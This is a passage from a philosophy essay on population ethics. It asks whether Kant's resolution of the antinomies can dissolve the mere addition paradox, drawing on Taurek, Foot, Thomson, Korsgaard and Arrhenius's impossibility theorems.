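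Two theories can still recommend the same policy. In the chapter on climate policy, Arrhenius and colleagues imagine that faster decarbonisation always increases both total and average welfare. The total and average views then both recommend full decarbonisation, even if they disagree about how much worse it would be to stop at 90 per cent.

Their more realistic example is a programme that improves the education and social status of young women in developing countries. They assume that it makes the women's lives better, speeds up economic growth and lowers the birth rate this century. The resulting fall in emissions would allow more good lives in later centuries than the programme prevents in this one. Total and average welfare would both rise, and the welfare of the worst-off might too, so almost any plausible theory favours the programme.

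The example shows only that the theories could agree, because it assumes all these effects rather than calculating them with a climate model. If the programme prevented more good lives this century than it made possible later, the total could fall while the average rose. Even when the theories agree about the best policy, a politician who has to give up some climate action to pass a health care bill needs to know how much worse the second-best climate policy would be.

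Another reason to expect agreement is that our choices affect only a small part of the total population. Suppose N people with average welfare m exist whatever we do, and we add n others. The change in the average is the sum of the differences between each newcomer's welfare and m, divided by N + n. If N is far larger than n, the divisor is almost the same for every option, so the average rule ranks the options much as a critical-level rule would with its critical level set at m. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove more general results of this kind in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, and argue that real background populations may be large enough for them to matter in practice. But the total and average rules still disagree about adding lives with welfare between zero and m.

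Limiting the theories to realistic population sizes does not remove every conflict either. Arrhenius and colleagues take 10^58 people as one possible upper limit, based on an estimate of how many simulated human lives the universe's available energy could support. If an excellent life is worth a hundred lives barely worth living, the total rule still ranks 10^58 of the poorer lives above any population of fewer than 10^56 excellent ones.

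The total and average rules may differ more in practice when animals are included. Arrhenius and colleagues suggest that when conditions change, the number of wild animals often changes much more than their average welfare. If so, and if animals count morally, the two rules could recommend very different climate policies.

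## Can Kant's solution be applied to moral paradoxes?

The total rule and the average rule often disagree about which of two populations is better, but both assume that one population can be better than another overall. Kant resolved the first antinomy by rejecting an assumption both sides shared, that the world has a total size. If the assumption about populations is also mistaken, "Z is better than A" and "A is better than Z" are both false, just as "the world is finite" and "the world is infinite" are both false in Kant's solution.

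The mere addition paradox would then disappear. It would be false that Z is better than A+ and false that Z is worse than A. It would be true that A+ is not worse than A, but only because no population is worse than any other overall. Cowie also argued that nothing is better than anything else, and took this to support moral error theory. People who reject only overall value can still believe that lives are good or bad for the people who live them, and that people have duties to one another.

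### "Worse for whom?"

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, John Taurek (1977) imagined six people who will die without a certain drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while the other five need only a fifth each. Most people think we ought to save the five, because five deaths are worse than one. Taurek supposes that the drug belongs to David and that we try to persuade him to give it up for this reason. David can reply, "Worse for whom?" It is worse for each of the five if they die, and worse for David if he does. Nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's, just as many people's minor headaches do not give anyone a migraine.

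Taurek thinks that if an outcome is simply worse, everyone ought to prefer the alternative. Since David has no moral defect if he prefers to survive, Taurek refuses to call the five deaths worse than David's. If Taurek owned the drug and all six were strangers, he would flip a coin to give each of them the same chance, even if there were fifty people on one side.

This argument has a gap, because David may be entitled to keep his drug even if five deaths are worse. Morality may not require people to give up their lives for the best outcome. Taurek replies by supposing that the drug is yours and David is someone you know and like. Many people think you may save him. But if the badness of five deaths created a duty to save the five, merely liking David could not cancel it, any more than it could cancel a contract to deliver the drug to them. This will not persuade people who think it is wrong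 to save David, or who think friendship is a weightier reason than Taurek allows. Many people will also be more confident that we should save fifty people instead of one than they are in any claim about what "worse" means.

### Foot, Thomson and Korsgaard

Taurek took the drug case from the philosopher Philippa Foot. In *Utilitarianism and the Virtues*, she suggested that there is "simply a blank" where consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes, see the best state of affairs. She noted that the goodness of total states of affairs has no role in Aristotle's ethics or in Rawls's account of justice. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview published by Voorhoeve (2009), she said that virtues and vices made sense to her but that she could not get a firm grasp of "good" in the abstract.

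Unlike Taurek, Foot thought that numbers could matter. Scheffler (1985) quotes her as saying that morality has a place for better and worse states of affairs, because benevolence aims at the good of others. A benevolent person who could ride out to rescue either a large group or a small one would have reason to rescue the large one. But that is a judgement about what benevolence favours, and justice may forbid acting on it. On this view, "Z is better than A" can mean at most that a benevolent person would prefer Z. The paradox might then return as a conflict among the benevolent person's preferences, since she could be glad of the newcomers in A+, want to raise them to the level of Z, and still prefer A to Z.

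Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that nothing is simply good, only good in some way, such as good for someone, good at chess or good to eat. If so, anyone who calls a population good has to say in what way. Defenders of overall value can reply with A. C. Ewing's definition of "better" as "what ought to be preferred", quoted in Arrhenius (2022), *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*. On that definition, people can argue about whether everyone ought to prefer Z, even if Z benefits nobody who would have lived in A.

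Christine Korsgaard holds that nothing can be important unless it is important to some person or animal. So what is good for you and what is good for me cannot be added into a total that is good for neither of us. Her claim plays the same role as Kant's doctrine that things in space and time are appearances. It explains why there is no overall total and does not depend on the paradoxes.

### What can still be ranked

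Even if only "better for someone" makes sense, we can still rank some outcomes. In *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, Muñoz (2022) gives Taurek the rule that one outcome is better than another exactly when it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose that your drug could save Betty alone, or both Aaron and Alex, who need half each. Saving Aaron and Alex is better than saving Aaron alone and wasting the rest, but saving Betty is neither better nor worse than either. "Not worse than" is therefore not transitive. Saving Aaron alone is not worse than saving Betty, and saving Betty is not worse than saving Aaron and Alex, but saving Aaron alone is worse than saving both.

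Some philosophers have tried to restore transitivity by treating a needless death as an extra fault, so that saving Aaron alone ranks below saving Betty. Muñoz answers with a case in which Aaron, Alex and Alice need a third of the drug each, while Betty and Boris need half each. Someone dies needlessly whether we save only Aaron, only Aaron and Alex, or only Betty, so the extra fault cannot distinguish these options, and the intransitivity returns.

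Parfit's imprecise comparisons also make "not worse than" intransitive, so this is not a serious objection to the rule. The rule has a bigger problem when different people exist in each outcome. If we apply it only to the people who exist in both, we get Temkin's cycle with Ann, Bob and Carol, in which each outcome is better than the next. A supporter of "better for" can avoid the cycle by comparing only outcomes that contain the same people. Then neither A nor Z is better than the other.

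### How closely the paradox resembles an antinomy

| | First antinomy | Mere addition paradox |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed claims | The world is finite. The world is infinite. | Z is better than A. A is better than Z. |
| Shared assumption | The world has a total size. | Populations have an overall value. |
| Reason to reject it | Things in space and time are appearances, and we never experience all of them as a whole. | Whatever is good is good for someone. |
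| What remains true | We can always look for an earlier event or a more distant place. | An outcome can be better or worse for particular people. |

Kant gave a proof for each side of his antinomies. In the mere addition paradox, there is a proof that Z is better than A, but the opposite claim rests on a judgement that most people find obvious. Arrhenius's sixth theorem is more like an antinomy, because its conditions support two arguments about the same pair of populations. One concludes that the huge, drab population is better, and the other concludes that the more fortunate population is at least as good.

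A larger difference is that Kant thought the shared assumption led to contradiction by itself, whereas the assumption of overall value does not, because the total rule is consistent for finite populations. A contradiction arises only when we add moral conditions such as Non-Elitism, and we can reject one of those rather than overall value. The paradoxes are therefore much weaker evidence against overall value than Kant thought the antinomies were against a complete world.

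### Whether the paradox returns when we have to choose

Someone who denies that either population is better may still have to choose between them. David Boonin thought this made the paradox easier to solve. Suppose we may choose A+ over A, ought to choose Z over A+, and ought to choose A over Z. Suppose also that we ought to choose A when all three are available. These claims contradict one another only if some principle connects choices between two options with choices among three.

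Gregory Kavka proposed such a principle: if we may choose X rather than Y, and Y rather than W, then we may choose X when all three are available. Parfit gave a counterexample. A woman may have a child with a mild disability rather than no child, and she may have no child rather than the same child without the disability. But if she could have the child with or without the disability, it would be wrong to choose to have the child with it.

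Arrhenius accepts the counterexample and proves his theorem without Kavka's principle. He assumes that in every situation at least one available option is not wrong. This version uses four options:

| Option | Who would live |
|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 |
| A+ | 10 people at 101 and 1,000 at 1 |
| Z | 1,010 people at 2 |
| D | 1,010 people at 3 |

1. It is wrong to choose an equal population when another equal population of the same size is available and everyone in it would be better off. So Z is wrong, because D is available.
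2. If it is wrong to choose an equal population, it is also wrong to choose an unequal one of the same size with a lower average. So A+ is wrong.
3. If it is wrong to choose a population that contains ten people at 101 and others with lives worth living, it is also wrong to choose just ten people at 100. So A is wrong.
4. For some excellent population, if it is wrong to choose that one, it is also wrong to choose any population of lives barely worth living. If A is such a population, D is wrong too. Anyone who thinks ten people are too few can multiply all the numbers by a billion.

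Every option is now wrong, which contradicts the assumption that at least one is not wrong. A similar argument works for "better than" without transitivity, if we assume that in any set of populations at least one is not worse than any other. Temkin's view therefore avoids the paradox only if he also rejects that assumption.

A defender of Taurek can reject step 2. Choosing Z is wrong because everyone would have been better off in D, but this reason doesn't apply to A+, since D would be far worse than A+ for the ten people at 101. Arrhenius supports this kind of step with an example in which George and Tony equally need your help in the garden. If a promise to your aunt makes it wrong to help Tony, it makes it wrong to help George too. But suppose you could just as easily bring George better tools. It is then wrong to help him without the tools, though not wrong to help Tony. So one option's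 being wrong makes another wrong only if the same reason applies to both. Arrhenius can reply that step 2 involves a favoured option and a disfavoured one, so if the favoured option is wrong, the other must be too. Taurek would deny that Z is favoured, because ten people lose 99 units each so that others can gain one.

We can also deny that some option must always be permissible. The paradox would then be a moral dilemma, and we should avoid getting into such situations. Arrhenius doubts that morality could make it logically impossible to avoid doing wrong. He also considers the view that the options are neither right nor wrong. But if we add an option in which everyone has a terrible life, choosing it is clearly wrong, so a theory with no verdict in such cases leaves out too much.

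Arrhenius calls step 3 the weakest, and in another theorem he replaces its premise with two that are harder to reject. One is that, for some number of horrible lives, it is wrong to add them when we could add lives worth living instead. The other is that it is wrong to give one person a tiny benefit when we could give a vast number of people a very large one. Taurek could probably accept both, because he compares people one at a time and a very large benefit far exceeds a tiny one. But the theorem also needs an egalitarian condition, and he can reject any condition that makes one person lose so that many others can each gain the same amount. Foot's view is more vulnerable because she accepts that numbers matter to benevolence, so she needs some other reason, perhaps one based on justice, to reject the levelling in step 2.

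### A result for deontologists

Deontologists think that some actions are wrong even if they would bring about the best outcome. Cato, Harada and Oshitani (2023), in *Repugnance at the Limit*, a University of Tokyo discussion paper, argue that the paradoxes affect most of them as well. Earlier theorems usually assume that we ought to choose one population over another if everyone in it is better off. A deontologist can deny this, since a gain of 0.001 units for each of four people might matter less than a broken promise. The Tokyo authors use these assumptions instead:

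- Of any two populations, either we ought to choose one rather than the other, or we may choose either. These relations are transitive.
- Limit aggregation: however much a group of people would lose, and however little each of the others would gain, we ought to choose the gains if enough people would receive them.

Their first result adds the assumption that we may always add people whose lives are worth living. Suppose A+ contains the ten people at 100 in A plus additional people at 1. Then we may choose A+ over A. If A+ is large enough, limit aggregation requires us to choose Z, where everyone is at 2, over A+. By transitivity, we ought to choose Z over A.

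Their second result replaces that extra assumption with a denial of the Sadistic Conclusion, the claim that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones.

1. We start with ten people at 100. We may add a huge crowd at 1 rather than one person at −2.
2. If the crowd is large enough, limit aggregation requires us to prefer a population of the same size with one person at −2 and everyone else at 2.
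3. By transitivity, we ought to choose that population rather than ten people at 100 and one at −2.

If one person at welfare −2 will exist anyway, we therefore ought to add a huge number of people at 2 rather than ten people at 100. This is the Repugnant Conclusion again, with one unhappy person added to both outcomes.

Cato and colleagues say that deontologists can reject limit aggregation only if they give no weight to total welfare. They point out that even Nozick thought rights might give way when enough good is at stake. But this doesn't establish their claim, because someone can let a million lives outweigh one person's rights and still deny that any number of one-unit gains could justify ruining ten lives. Supporters of limited aggregation hold a view like this. Cato and colleagues also cite Norcross's speed-limit case, which is better evidence for their premise.

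They accept that a rule avoids both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion if it always favours the population whose worst-off member is better off. But such a rule also forbids adding anyone worse off than the current worst-off person, however good the new life would be.

Transitivity is also open to doubt here. In Parfit's example, the woman may choose the child with a disability rather than no child, and no child rather than the child without a disability, but not the child with a disability rather than the same child without it. If he is right, "may be chosen rather than" is not transitive, and both Tokyo proofs fail. Arrhenius's theorem avoids this problem but depends on a stronger egalitarian premise.

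Together, the results show that denying overall value is not enough to avoid the paradoxes. Taurek avoids them because he also refuses to let small gains to many people add up to outweigh a large loss to one, and he has to apply this to choices as well as outcomes. This refusal also requires him to flip a coin between saving one life and saving fifty.

### Both sides true in different respects

Kant resolved the conflict between freedom and natural causation differently, by arguing that both claims can be true if each is limited to its own domain. Thomas Nagel's distinction between two standpoints suggests a moral version. We can see the world from a personal standpoint, as particular people with our own lives and attachments, or from an impersonal standpoint, as one person among many whose welfare matters no more than anyone else's.

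This distinction fits Sidgwick's dualism quite well. Giving up some of your happiness for a stranger's greater gain is worse from your personal standpoint and better from the impersonal one. But the distinction doesn't help with A and Z. When we compare two populations of strangers, we have no personal stake in either, so both conflicting judgements come from the impersonal standpoint.

Even in Sidgwick's case, the comparison with Kant is weak. Kant uses his two domains to answer different questions, such as why the liar lied and whether he is to blame, whereas Nagel's two standpoints lead to different answers to the same question, whether you should make the sacrifice. You still have to decide, and Nagel doubted that the two standpoints could always be reconciled.

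Thomson's view suggests another way for both sides to be right. Everyone agrees that Z is better in total welfare and that A is better in how well each person lives. If, as Thomson holds, nothing is simply better, there is no further fact about which population is better overall. But Arrhenius's theorem shows that people who have to choose still need to decide which respect matters more.

### Infinite totals

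Kant's treatment of infinite series also resembles the problem of infinite populations, although he did not apply his solution to welfare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that the complete series of conditions is never given to us, but only "set as a task". Similarly, if infinitely many people are at welfare level 1 and infinitely many at −1, there is no total to find. We can still add up the difference an act makes to each person we affect, and extend the calculation as far as we like.

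The reasons are different, however. Kant thought that a series of appearances does not exist as a complete whole apart from our tracing it, whereas the people in an infinite universe exist whether or not anyone counts them. Their welfare has no total because the result depends on the order in which we add it. Being infinite does not by itself prevent a series from having a total, since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … equals 1. The conflict between the Pareto principle and full impartiality also remains even if nobody adds anything up. Nor can the comparison help with the Repugnant Conclusion, which arises for finite populations, where welfare does have a total.

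### What the model supports

Kant's example does not support accepting contradictions, because he never accepted one. Someone who thinks that Z is both better and not better than A, in the same sense, has to follow Priest rather than Kant.

The idea of a lasting illusion is more useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant thought that reason mistakes its own need to connect ideas for a fact about things. Benevolence might lead us to a similar mistake, as we consider one more person, and then another, until we think of "everyone's good" as a single thing with a size. This would explain why the question about A and Z still seems to have an answer even to people who doubt that it does. But Huemer's view that we cannot grasp large numbers also predicts that the paradox will keep seeming compelling, so we cannot tell from its persistence which belief is the mistake.

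The best reason to take Kant's model seriously is that it directs us to look for an assumption that both sides share. The existence of overall value is a real candidate, but rejecting it needs support from outside the paradoxes, as Kant's idealism had from outside the antinomies. Korsgaard's claim that whatever is good is good for someone could provide this support. The non-identity problem is the hardest test of her claim. If we use up resources rather than conserve them, different people will live in the next century, so our choice will be worse for nobody. On Korsgaard's claim, it therefore cannot make the outcome worse. We might still have a duty to conserve resources, but it would need a different reason.
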